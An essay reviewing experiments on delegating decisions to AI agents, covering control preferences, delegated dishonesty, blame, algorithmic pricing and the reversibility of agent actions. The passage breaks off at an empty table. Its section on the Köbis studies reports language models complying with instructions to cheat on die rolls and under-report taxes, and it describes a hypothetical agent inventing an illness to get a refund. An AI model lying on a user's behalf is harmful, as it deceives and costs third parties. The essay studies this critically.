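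The participants were closer to the second case. People and the system together outperformed the system alone when the system did the delegating, but not when people did. Teaching participants the rule helped only slightly, even though they tried to follow it and applied it consistently, because they could not tell which photographs they were likely to get wrong. The researchers found little or no bias against the AI.

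*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. The same review reports that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations from an agent may therefore do little to help its user decide which tasks to hand over.

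### Letting people adjust the result

A small amount of control can make people much more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) first asked 288 participants to forecast how 20 high school students had scored on a standardized maths test. A statistical model was available, which participants knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

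One group had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, with no changes allowed. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model, and a third could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. A fourth group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and they earned more as a result. The researchers had expected some of the changes to make the forecasts worse, as people's adjustments often do, but a model's forecast can still be more accurate than one a person makes alone even after the changes make it slightly worse.

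A second study varied how large the permitted adjustments were and found that this made surprisingly little difference to how many people chose the model. People seem to have wanted some say in the result but not to have cared much about how much they got. In a third study, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

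In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred using another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the effect may have little to do with machines.

### Experiments with language models

*Choose Your Agent* gave 243 people access to a language model in a bargaining game. They played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, so each person's choices also affected the others. Everyone played one game with each of three versions of the model, and on each turn a player could act alone or use it. The adviser proposed a move that the player could edit. The coach commented on the player's draft. The delegate made the move, and the player could not veto it.

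Asked which version they would want if they played again, 44 percent of participants chose the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted none. The researchers see a mismatch between preference and performance, because groups did best with the delegate. But the evidence for that advantage is weak. On a scale where 1 is the highest total the group could have reached, access to the delegate raised the score by 0.084 over human-only groups. The p-value was 0.033 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.10 after. The human-only groups also came from an earlier study, rather than being randomly assigned in this one.

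It was also not clear to players who preferred the adviser that they were giving up something better. The instructions deliberately left out that the model tended to outperform people, and its lead was small. In simulations, groups made up entirely of agents scored 0.595, compared with 0.537 for the human groups.

Players' actions differed from their stated preferences. About 65 percent let the delegate make at least one proposal, more than three times the share who said they wanted it again. Players also switched between the delegate's proposals and their own within a game. In games with the delegate, 160 of the accepted trades began with its proposals and 186 with the players' own. Most keep-or-delegate experiments would miss this switching because they treat each decision as a separate problem.

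*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) examines how people delegate rather than whether they do. Its 296 participants had an AI agent make paid lottery choices for them, and chose whether to give it their own past choices or a prompt they had written. They also earned money for correctly guessing how well the agent would predict their choices with each kind of information. These guesses make it possible to identify people who expect the agent to do better with their past choices but give it the prompt anyway. Such people must want something besides accuracy, possibly control.

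Expectations of accuracy also matter. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants who were more confident in an AI's accuracy were substantially more likely to hand decisions over to it, while knowledge about AI had no reliable effect. Participants given new evidence about the AI revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require. A person may therefore keep underusing an agent after it improves, even if they have no particular desire to stay in control.

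### Telling the explanations apart

A bare choice between keeping and delegating cannot show why someone kept the decision. Each explanation needs its own comparison.

| Explanation | What people would do | Design that can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| They like control | Keep decisions they believe the delegate would make better | Measure beliefs first, or have people value the outcomes without the decision attached |
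| They misjudge themselves | Keep cases they get wrong and delegate cases they get right | Ask how sure they are in each case and compare this with their accuracy |
| They lose trust after errors | Delegate less once they have seen the delegate fail | Randomly assign who sees the errors |
| They avoid responsibility | Delegate more when they would be blamed for a bad result | Vary who is blamed or harmed while keeping the odds the same |
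| Their preferences are unusual | Keep matters of taste but delegate tasks with a right answer | Give the same people both kinds of task |

In the shape experiment, nearly all the mistakes were in delegating too little, as a liking for control would predict. Poor self-knowledge or random carelessness would produce mistakes in both directions. In the 2012 quiz experiment, 26 participants bet on themselves at least once when they thought the partner's bet was better, but 15 made the opposite choice at least once. Some of the first group were probably just being inconsistent, which is a reason to read small premiums cautiously.

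Participants never saw how the algorithms' choices turned out, so loss of trust after errors cannot explain the shape results. It could well add to the reluctance in experiments that do give feedback, since Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

If the wish to avoid responsibility strongly encouraged delegation in decisions that affect only oneself, people would have delegated more on the loss trials, where they had a bad outcome to regret. They delegated on 29 percent of both kinds of trial. Candrian and Scherer found that possible losses strengthen the preference for AI, but they compared an AI with a human delegate, so the findings don't conflict. People may dislike having a person lose their money more than having a machine lose it, and still prefer to take the risk themselves.

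In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, the premium was higher when the principal and agent had similar or identical interests than when their interests were further apart. This counts against the idea that people generally keep decisions because they fear the agent wants something different.

### From a single choice to an agent with many steps

In the laboratory, keeping a decision costs money but takes almost no effort. Choosing between two shapes takes a few seconds, whereas arranging a trip can take an evening. A control premium of 15 percent on a €235 fare would be about €35, and many people would pay more than that to avoid two hours of searching. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how often people will insist on doing a tedious task themselves. They may be a better guide to consequential steps such as approving the payment, where deciding takes little time and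 the premium grows with the amount at stake.

A task with many steps can also be divided. Someone who lets an agent search, compare and fill in the forms but presses the final button has kept one decision and delegated perhaps twenty. An experiment that offered only all-or-nothing delegation might record this person as refusing to delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of 289 American adults, written answers showed a preference for this kind of division, with the AI doing much of the work and the person keeping oversight, approval or the final decision. These are stated preferences, but they fit the finding that people readily accept a model once they have a small say in the result.

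Dividing a task again requires self-knowledge, because the traveller has to judge which steps they do better than the agent. There is little reason to think they will find this easier than the participants did with photographs. A wrong judgement may also do more harm here, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

Participants in these experiments often knew the delegate's success rate, but users of an AI agent rarely do, and it isn't clear how much this uncertainty adds to their reluctance to delegate. When Owens and colleagues gave some participants more information about their partner, the preference for control almost disappeared in the pooled choices, but the average premium calculated person by person went up.

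Studies of real agents are much closer to ordinary delegation than experiments with a choice between shapes, but they lack a benchmark for how much control people should keep. Pochampally and colleagues observed 20 computer science undergraduates using an agent that could send emails, write files and run commands. An email to a colleague has no fixed prize or known probability of success, so researchers can't establish that a student who insisted on writing it personally kept too much control.

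## Experiments on delegating choices that affect other people

In most of the experiments on keeping or delegating a decision, a participant who chose badly lost only their own money. But much of what people ask AI agents to do also affects someone else. Suppose the traveller cancels the Lisbon trip and tells the agent, "Get my money back for the flight." The airline gives refunds only for illness, so the agent writes that the traveller is ill. Without the agent, the traveller would have had to make up the illness themselves rather than just ask for the money.

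A person who gives an agent a goal but leaves the method open can profit from a lie without requesting it or even knowing about it. If the lie comes out, the person can also blame the agent. Companies have already tried blaming their software. When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that fares at Lufthansa, its main domestic competitor, had risen sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and the head of Germany's cartel office answered that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) treated this remark as a claim about how people behave and tested it in *Hiding Behind Machines*.

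### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured cheating with a standard task in which people report die rolls for money. Each roll paid the reported number in cents. Everybody saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

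In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

| How the rolls were reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| By the participant | Reporting every roll accurately | 95% |
| By a program following explicit rules | Telling it to report each of the six possible rolls as it fell | About 75% |
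| By a program trained on examples | Choosing, out of three datasets, the one in which reports matched rolls | About 50% |
| By a program given a general goal | Setting a dial with seven positions to "maximize accuracy", at the opposite end from "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of asking for a lie explicitly. A participant who wants to cheat with explicit rules has to enter something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", while one who turns a dial towards profit can get the same result without spelling out the lie. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell from 95 to 75 percent under explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Even when they have to spell out the lie, some people seem willing to have a machine report it when they would not do so themselves.

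Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so a participant who turned the dial at random would have had a 14 percent chance of being classed as honest, close to the 15 percent observed. Some of the drop may therefore reflect indifference to the setting, although changing the labels on the dial did not change the result. A false report harms other people about as much whether it comes from greed or from a carelessly chosen goal.

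A second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional. The researchers expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half did so regardless of the method offered. Those who delegated were about as honest as the participants in the first study who had to delegate, so the vaguer methods still changed what people asked for.

### Human and AI delegates

People usually instruct AI agents in writing, and the results were less alarming when participants did so. Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions for a language model and for a human delegate. By the participants' own account, about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40 percent. The study found no evidence that people asked the model to cheat more than they asked the human.

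The human and AI delegates differed far more. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them up to 50 cents for doing what the writer wanted. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, about half of them refused anyway. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. The gap remained when the models received instructions written for humans and the humans received instructions written for models.

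When participants lied about a die roll, only the experimenters lost money. In a further study, participants earned income by sorting numbers and then declared it, knowing that a 35 percent tax would go to the Red Cross. Here they did want slightly more under-reporting from a model than from a human delegate. On average, they wanted the model to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human to declare 85.0 percent.

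Models carried out 61 percent of the requests to declare no income, and human delegates carried out 26 percent. Humans and models refused equally often, declaring the full income in 35 percent of these cases, according to the working paper by Köbis and colleagues. The difference was that humans declared part of the income in 39 percent of cases, while models did so in only 4 percent. A human delegate may soften a bad instruction without openly refusing it, whereas these models mostly either refused or complied fully.

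The researchers also tested three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting the specific outcome is dishonest, and an outright prohibition on misreporting it. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's instruction. The prohibition at the end of the user's instruction worked best in both tasks. In the die task, it was the only warning that got mostly honest reports from all four models. GPT-4 responded well to all six combinations of warning and placement, but the three newer models usually kept cheating under the other five. In the tax task, the milder warnings also worked when placed after the user's instruction, except with Llama.

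This result is awkward for developers, who would prefer one general warning to a separate prohibition for every task. Task-specific prohibitions also do little to stop users who want to cheat, since those users won't add them. The prohibitions are more useful to people who don't want an agent to lie on their behalf.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the compliance rates may not describe the agents people use in late 2026. The findings about the first three methods of instruction do not depend on any language model, because the programs in those studies consisted of a few simple rules.

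People can also get dishonest results without giving any instructions, by choosing a delegate with a record of dishonesty. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose a delegate based on its past reports of die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest delegates, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. The habit predates AI. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, cited in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people who had to share money tended to choose the delegates who would give away the least. Someone who picks a shopping agent for its record of winning refunds may also be choosing a dishonest agent without realizing it.

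People sometimes behave better when they delegate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes bargaining experiments in which people acted more fairly through an agent they had programmed. It also describes a game in which a group loses money unless its members contribute enough to a common goal. Groups succeeded significantly more often when their members chose or programmed agents to play for them, though most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. Programming an agent means deciding in advance how to treat the other side, which may encourage people to think about what is fair.

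### Whether the blame moves to the machine

In the experiment behind *Hiding Behind Machines*, whose final version is Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), 149 participants at a German university each solved ten visual puzzles. They then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The computer drew one of the ten answers at random, and if it was right, a third participant received extra money. The delegate was another person for some participants and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Before choosing, participants saw how well the possible delegates had performed.

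The third participant could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4. They set an amount for each possible case without knowing which had occurred. Converted into euros, the average adjustments were:

| Available delegate | Outcome | If the decider used their own answers | If the decider delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Good | +2.03 | +2.09 | 0.07 |
| Human | Bad | +0.73 | +0.83 | 0.10 |
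| Machine | Good | +2.38 | +2.70 | 0.32 |
| Machine | Bad | +0.85 | +1.30 | 0.44 |

The average decider received a bonus even after a bad outcome, so escaping punishment here meant getting a larger bonus. Only the last difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment by delegating to a machine but not by delegating to a person.

The evidence for that contrast is thin because the paper reports no direct test of whether the 44 cents gained by delegating to a machine differs from the 10 cents gained by delegating to a human. People who delegated to the machine also received 32 cents more after a good outcome. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, participants may simply have approved of using the machine, regardless of blame.

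The deciders took little advantage of the leniency. Fifty-six percent delegated to the machine and 46 percent to the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, which suggests they were trying to get the third participant paid.

Other studies disagree about where the blame goes. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that after a morally bad outcome, people held a human more responsible if their teammate was an AI than if it was another human. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had followed selfish advice, and shifted slightly less responsibility onto an AI adviser than onto a human one (average scores of 35.74 and 37.79). In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and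 Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a hacking attack in which one party gave instructions and the other carried them out. In the conditions with a medium degree of agency, they blamed the party that did the hacking more than the one that gave the instructions, whether the hacker was the human or the AI.

People can also blame themselves for their decisions. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had people decide jointly with either another human or a machine how to divide money. Participants felt no less responsible or guilty when their partner was a machine than when it was a human.

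These studies measured different things, including money, ratings of other people and feelings of guilt, so their results don't contradict each other outright. Together they give the traveller little reason to expect the airline to blame the agent for the false claim of illness.

The evidence is similarly divided on whether people want to give such choices to machines at all. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that participants hesitated to delegate tasks affecting third parties to a machine and that impartial observers were rather critical of those who did. Neither trust in the machine nor its perceived usefulness explained the reluctance, and Gogoll and Uhl suggest that people may object to any use of machines in moral matters. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) reports an aversion that persisted even when the decisions turned out well.

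In 2026, by contrast, Hüholt and Szech found that participants preferred AI delegates for moral decisions, and the puzzle experiment found no clear preference. The two studies that found aversion appeared years before most people had used a language model. Attitudes may have changed since then, but differences between the tasks could also explain the conflicting results.

### Handing prices to an algorithm

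A firm's price affects its competitor's earnings and its customers' costs. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants run firms in markets with two sellers. In each round, 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less. If the prices were equal, the firms split the customers. Two firms charging 4 earned 4 × 30 = 120 each. A firm that charged 3 while its rival charged 4 earned 3 × 60 = 180, and the rival earned nothing.

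The algorithm had learned in simulations to keep prices high. It started at a price of 4 and kept that price as long as the rival did. If the rival charged less, it dropped to 1, and it returned to 4 only after both firms had charged 1 in the same round. One group of participants had no algorithm, a second could let it set all their prices for a whole game, and a third could receive its recommendations and override them. Everyone played five games of many rounds, with a new rival in each game.

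Before each game, participants in the second and third groups saw the average profits from an earlier experiment, in which the researchers had decided who used the algorithm:

| | Rival uses it | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| You use it | 2120 | 1190 |
| You do not | 1577 | 1313 |

If the rival uses the algorithm, using it too earns 2120 − 1577 = 543 more than pricing by hand. If the rival doesn't, using it loses 1313 − 1190 = 123. On these figures, the algorithm pays only if the rival has it as well. A participant usually can't know that in advance, but can estimate the probability p that the rival will use it. The expected gain from using it is then

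543p − 123(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 123 ÷ 666, or about 0.18. Anyone who thought there was at least a one in five chance that the rival would use the algorithm should therefore have used it, if they cared only about expected profit.

On average, 53 percent of participants let an algorithm set their prices when they had to commit to it for the whole game, and 82 percent used it when they could override it. This fits the earlier finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people accept a model more readily if they can change its output. Use of the algorithm fell in both groups as participants gained experience.

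One reason was that some human rivals repeatedly undercut the algorithm. In about a third of the markets where only one firm had delegated, the rival charged 3 to take all the customers, then charged 1 to bring the algorithm back to 4, and repeated the cycle. This earned the rival an average of (180 + 30) ÷ 2 = 105 per round, less than the 120 from charging 4 every round, but the firm with the algorithm earned only (0 + 30) ÷ 2 = 15. Participants had practised against the algorithm, so the researchers think many knowingly gave up money to do better than their opponent.

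The profits in this experiment differed from those in the table. Under full delegation, average profits per round were higher with the algorithm than without it, at 120 against 95 if the rival also used it and 57 against 50 if the rival did not. However, in the first game, 59 percent of participants who used it when their rival did not earned less than the average firm in a market where nobody used it. They could also see their rivals earning more, which gave them little encouragement to try again.

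In the first game, full delegation to the algorithm raised the average market price by 0.64 compared with the group that had no algorithm. By the last game, the price was highest without an algorithm, at about 3.1, compared with 2.7 with full delegation and 2.2 with recommendations. Participants who received recommendations often overrode them, especially when the algorithm recommended the low price needed to end a price war. This prolonged the price wars, which reduced participants' profits but benefited customers.

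### How specific to be, and who answers for the result

The die experiments suggest that instructions should state how the agent may treat other people as well as what it should achieve. The traveller could write, "Ask for a refund, give the real reason for cancelling, and tell me if they refuse." This gives the agent much less latitude to invent an illness. It also makes clear that a lie would exceed the agent's authority. Under the original instruction, the traveller could deny having authorized a lie, but had not ruled one out.

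Specific instructions will not make a dishonest person honest, since a quarter of participants cheated even with explicit rules. They mainly help people who would be uncomfortable asking for a lie but might not look closely at how an agent got its result. Specific instructions also have a drawback in negotiations. The pricing algorithm followed a fixed rule, and some rivals who had learned the rule used it against the algorithm's owner. It may be better to set firm rules about honesty and leave the agent some freedom over what to offer and when.

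The studies of blame are too inconsistent to show that fear of criticism will keep people careful. Feier and colleagues therefore argue for rules that hold companies, and ultimately individuals, liable for harm their artificial agents cause. Even without such rules, there is a good case that the traveller should be held responsible for the letter to the airline. The traveller chose the goal, left the method open and would have kept the refund, while the airline had no say. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may also leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Any record the agent keeps will include the traveller's instruction.

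### Small stakes and strangers

It is reasonable to doubt how much these results show, because participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls and some may have treated the task as a game. Larger sums would increase the temptation to lie but also make lying harder to excuse, so it isn't obvious in which direction the small stakes bias the results.

Köbis and colleagues point out that behaviour in the die task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, and that behaviour in the tax game tracks real tax compliance. This is good evidence that the tasks measure honesty, but weaker evidence about delegation, because it concerns what people do themselves. The comparison between methods of instruction is probably safer to generalize than the percentages, since the stakes were the same in every condition.

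Vague goals have also caused trouble where the stakes were high. Köbis and colleagues mention rent-setting software that its maker, RealPage, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage over what it called an algorithmic pricing scheme that harmed millions of renters.

A more serious limitation is that participants in these experiments did not know the people they affected and would not have to deal with them again. The pricing experiment came closest to a real relationship because participants played many rounds against the same rival, but the rival changed after every game and the customers were simulated. People who use agents often have them contact colleagues, landlords or friends. If the agent tells Marta that the traveller is ill, she may ask about it when they next meet, and the traveller will have to keep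 up the lie or admit to it. This could make people more careful about what they let an agent say, but none of these experiments tested that.

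## Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

Someone who hands over a task still has to decide which actions the agent may take. Arranging the Lisbon trip involves perhaps twenty. A mistake in most of them, such as searching a mailbox or comparing fares, wastes no more than a few minutes of the traveller's time, but a wrong payment or message can do lasting harm. Two properties help to tell these actions apart. An action's stakes are how much someone loses if it is wrong. Its reversibility is whether anyone can undo it and, if so, who can, how much money or effort that takes, and how long it remains possible.

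### What it takes to undo an action

In classical planning, the branch of AI that studies how to choose sequences of actions, an action is reversible if further actions can restore the state that preceded it. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a way to screen agents' actions for risk, notes that later researchers refined this yes-or-no definition into degrees. Degrees suit everyday actions better because an undo can exist and still be of little use. A user needs to know whether there is an undo, who controls it, how long it lasts, how much money or effort it takes, and who has already seen or relied on the result.

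In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. First, there must be a full record of that state. Second, whoever wants to undo the action must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. Third, nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A log of the agent's actions doesn't guarantee any condition beyond the first. If someone has already read a message from the agent, the action can't be fully undone, even if the log shows exactly what the agent wrote.

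Whether an action can be undone can depend on details that few users know. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab without saving, and then restored the tab. Chromium and Firefox restored all the text in a plain box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in an editor with formatting. So an agent that closes a tab containing a half-written complaint might lose all of it, depending on the browser and the type of text box.

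Undoing an action often depends on somebody else. A traveller can delete a calendar entry, but only the airline can refund a fare. Time limits also vary, as Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Interaction to Impact*, which classifies the consequences of actions on a phone. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message for only two minutes. A customer can cancel an online order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards. Zhang and colleagues classify the side effects of undoing separately, since cancelling an order may trigger more emails, and reverting a shared document may leave the mistake in its editing history.

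Other people's reliance on the result is probably the easiest part to overlook. Waghmare and Sufi edited a text file as an agent would, made a later edit on someone else's behalf, and then restored a copy from before the first edit, which erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions preserved the later edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

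The same thing happened with Git, which many programmers use to record versions of their code. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, the usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the latest version history and left the agent's in place. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against that original state would have passed despite the lost row.

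### Eight actions compared

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The first covers actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. An action is restorable if it meets all three of their conditions. A compensable action can't be undone exactly, but a further action can produce an acceptable result at a known and limited cost. An action is hard to recover from if fixing it takes another person, an outside process or open-ended effort. It is irreversible if nothing can recall it or make up for it.

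The table applies these classes to eight common actions.

| Action | Is there an undo? | Who controls it? | How long does it last? | What does it cost? | Who may have seen or relied on the result? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Yes, edit or delete it | The user | Until the email goes out | Seconds | Nobody | Restorable |
| Send an email | A brief recall at most, then only a correction | The mail service, then nobody | Seconds or minutes, if at all | A second message, perhaps some embarrassment | The recipient and anyone they forward it to | Irreversible |
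| Buy a refundable fare | Yes, cancel it | The airline, under its fare rules | Until the deadline in those rules | Any fee, and a wait for the money | Anyone who knows the arrival time | Compensable |
| Buy a non-refundable fare | Only if the airline makes an exception | The airline | No guaranteed period | Up to the whole fare | Anyone who knows the arrival time | Hard to recover from |
| Delete a file with a backup | Yes, restore it | Whoever holds the backup | Until the backup expires | Minutes, plus any work since the backup | Anyone who needed the file in the meantime | Restorable |
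| Delete a file without a backup | No | Nobody | Not applicable | Redoing the work, if that is possible | Anyone who needed the file | Irreversible |
| Change code on one's own computer | Yes, if the earlier version is on record | The programmer | As long as the record exists | Seconds, or longer after further changes | Nobody | Restorable |
| Publish a code change | Partly, by publishing a fix | The programmer writes it, but each user has to install it | No deadline, but harm can build up | A new release and the users' time | Everyone who has run the code | Compensable at best |

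An action's class depends on circumstances. A backup restores a file only if it works, and many people never test theirs. Publishing code that nobody has downloaded yet is not much different from changing it locally. Waghmare and Sufi therefore argue that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

An action's class can also depend on what was wrong with it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible. The two classifications fit different mistakes. If the agent gives Marta the wrong landing time, a second message the same evening repairs the error, but no message can undo the disclosure if the agent forwards her the traveller's medical records. An agent's permission to send email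 covers both cases, so it makes sense to judge that permission by the worse one.

### Where stakes, reversibility and visibility come apart

Many irreversible actions are trivial, although people often use "irreversible" to mean "serious". Clearing a calculator app's history can't be undone, for example, but the loss rarely matters. Language models can also mistake irreversible actions for serious ones. In a 2024 test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as having a significant impact, even though the history was already empty.

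A serious action can be easy to reverse. Switching off a burglar alarm leaves a house unprotected until someone switches it back on, which takes one tap. A third property, external visibility, is whether people other than the user see the result. Every guest sees a wrong room number in a meeting invitation, but a single edit corrects it. If an agent deletes the only copy of a user's thesis, nobody else sees it, but the user may lose a year of work.

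An undo is only useful to someone who notices that they need it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of turning off a garden watering system from a phone. If the command fails, the owner may find out only from the water bill. For an action that can go wrong without anyone noticing, the expected loss from a mistake is roughly

expected loss = q × c + (1 − q) × L,

where L is the loss if nobody undoes the mistake, c is the cost of undoing it, and q is the chance that somebody notices and undoes it in time.

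Suppose the agent buys the €210 refundable ticket for the wrong Monday and the airline charges €20 to cancel. If the traveller has a 90 percent chance of reading the confirmation and noticing the mistake in time, the expected loss is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 210 = €39. If the chance is only 50 percent, it is €115. The same mistake with the €140 non-refundable ticket costs €140 whether or not the traveller notices. The refundable ticket is therefore safer for an agent to buy in both cases, but most of its advantage disappears when the chance of noticing falls to 50 percent.

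Visibility raises q here because Marta may spot a wrong arrival time before the traveller does. It also raises c, because once she and three colleagues have planned around that time, correcting it takes more messages and apologies.

Reversibility matters even when the agent makes no mistakes, because people change their minds. If the Lisbon meeting moves to Wednesday while the agent is still comparing flights, the traveller loses nothing, but after the purchase the traveller may have to pay a fee or lose the fare. Zhai and colleagues argue that improving the agent's model cannot remove this cost, because it comes from what the agent has already done. It helps to take the steps that are hard to undo last. For instance, an agent could wait to write to Marta until the ticket is certain.

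Their measure of the problem is less convincing. They calculate the share ρ of an agent's available tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo, and infer that in a run of n actions, at least (1 − ρ)n on average will be difficult or impossible to undo. That would be true if agents used all their tools equally often. An agent with three search tools and one payment tool has ρ = 0.75, so the formula gives at least five such actions in a run of 20, but the agent might search 19 times and pay once. Waghmare and Sufi classified 115 of 536 real tools, or 21 percent, as irreversible, whereas Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its service for developers are irreversible. The two figures come from different definitions and samples, but the large gap suggests that agents rarely use their irreversible tools.

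### Disagreement over the labels

Even people with training and plenty of time find reversibility hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues developed their classification, which has 10 general and 35 specific categories, in workshops with 12 specialists in language models, AI safety and user interfaces. For reversibility, it separates actions that can be undone in one step, in several steps, only within a time limit, or only with outside help, and actions that become harder to undo at later stages. Fifteen people then recorded 250 sequences of phone actions, focusing on those they would not want an agent to perform on its own.

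Two annotators labelled each sequence, and a third settled any disagreements. The first two agreed only 55.5 percent of the time about reversibility, but 95.0 percent of the time about the overall level of impact. The researchers had defined impact by what the annotator would let an agent do. It was minimal if the agent could go ahead, moderate if the annotator would want to confirm first, and significant if the annotator would rather do the task personally. People seem to find it much easier to say whether they want to be involved in an action than whether they could undo it.

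The gap in agreement probably overstates how much harder reversibility is to label than impact. Reversibility had five labels and impact had three, so chance agreement was more likely for impact. Some disagreements may also have been harmless, such as those over whether an undo takes one step or several.

Waghmare and Sufi's review of 148 tools had a similar result. The reviewer's class matched the one in their draft list for 75 tools, was more severe for 67 and less severe for 6. The reviewer was Sufi, who mostly approved ratings proposed by an AI, so this is not an independent check on the list. Reasons for the differences included whether somebody outside might see the result and who could carry out the recovery. Two people who agree on the facts about an action can still give it different labels if only one of them has outsiders in mind. A user will therefore learn more by asking about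 control, time, cost and reliance separately than by looking for a single label.

The labels supplied with a tool are not a safe basis for sorting its actions. Many tools come with standard hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive", which an agent's software can use to decide when to ask for permission. Waghmare and Sufi found that the hints implied a different class from the one they had assigned for 118 of 481 tools. The format also has no hint for actions that someone can compensate for at a price, so it cannot describe a refundable fare properly. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which presents a recovery system for agents that operate several apps, recommends that an undo screen show which steps it will restore and mark those it can't. Otherwise, users may believe that one button will undo everything.

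### What people say about risk

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) made an early attempt to explain which tasks people would hand to AI. They proposed four factors (motivation, difficulty, risk and trust) but left out reversibility. Motivation covers how much a person enjoys or values doing the task. Difficulty includes effort, expertise, creativity and social skill. Risk consists of accountability, uncertainty and the impact of failure. Trust consists of the machine's ability, whether it shares the person's values, and how much the person needs it to explain itself.

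The survey covered 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to cleaning the house, and drew about 1,000 responses. Each respondent rated one task and chose among four arrangements, from no AI at all to full automation. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with belief in the machine's ability, at 0.52 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to an expert. After correction for the number of tests, neither risk nor motivation correlated significantly with willingness to delegate.

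This doesn't show that people ignore risk. Someone who believes that an AI can do a task reliably already thinks failure is unlikely, so the trust ratings may already reflect part of the effect of risk. The impact question was whether failure would do substantial harm, and a respondent might well have said no because they expected to be able to fix it. With five responses per task, the survey also had little power to detect differences between tasks. Respondents who imagined doing the same task themselves agreed on how much to delegate only slightly more than they would by chance.

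The more recent survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked about 45 tasks for AI agents. Respondents wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They were especially willing to delegate communication and travel, where actions such as sending a message or buying a ticket are often hard to undo. But the survey asked how much of the task the AI should do, not who should take the final step. The researchers also did not design the tasks to vary in reversibility, so the survey can't show how reversibility affects people's willingness to delegate.

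*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners cared whether they could undo an agent's action as well as whether it matched what they wanted.

### The OpenClaw study and delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues make the stronger claim that irreversibility and external visibility matter more to people than stakes alone. In their study, 20 students each did five tasks with the OpenClaw agent and rated the agent after each task on scales from 1 to 5. The first two columns of labels below are the researchers' own.

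| Task | Stakes | Reversibility | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
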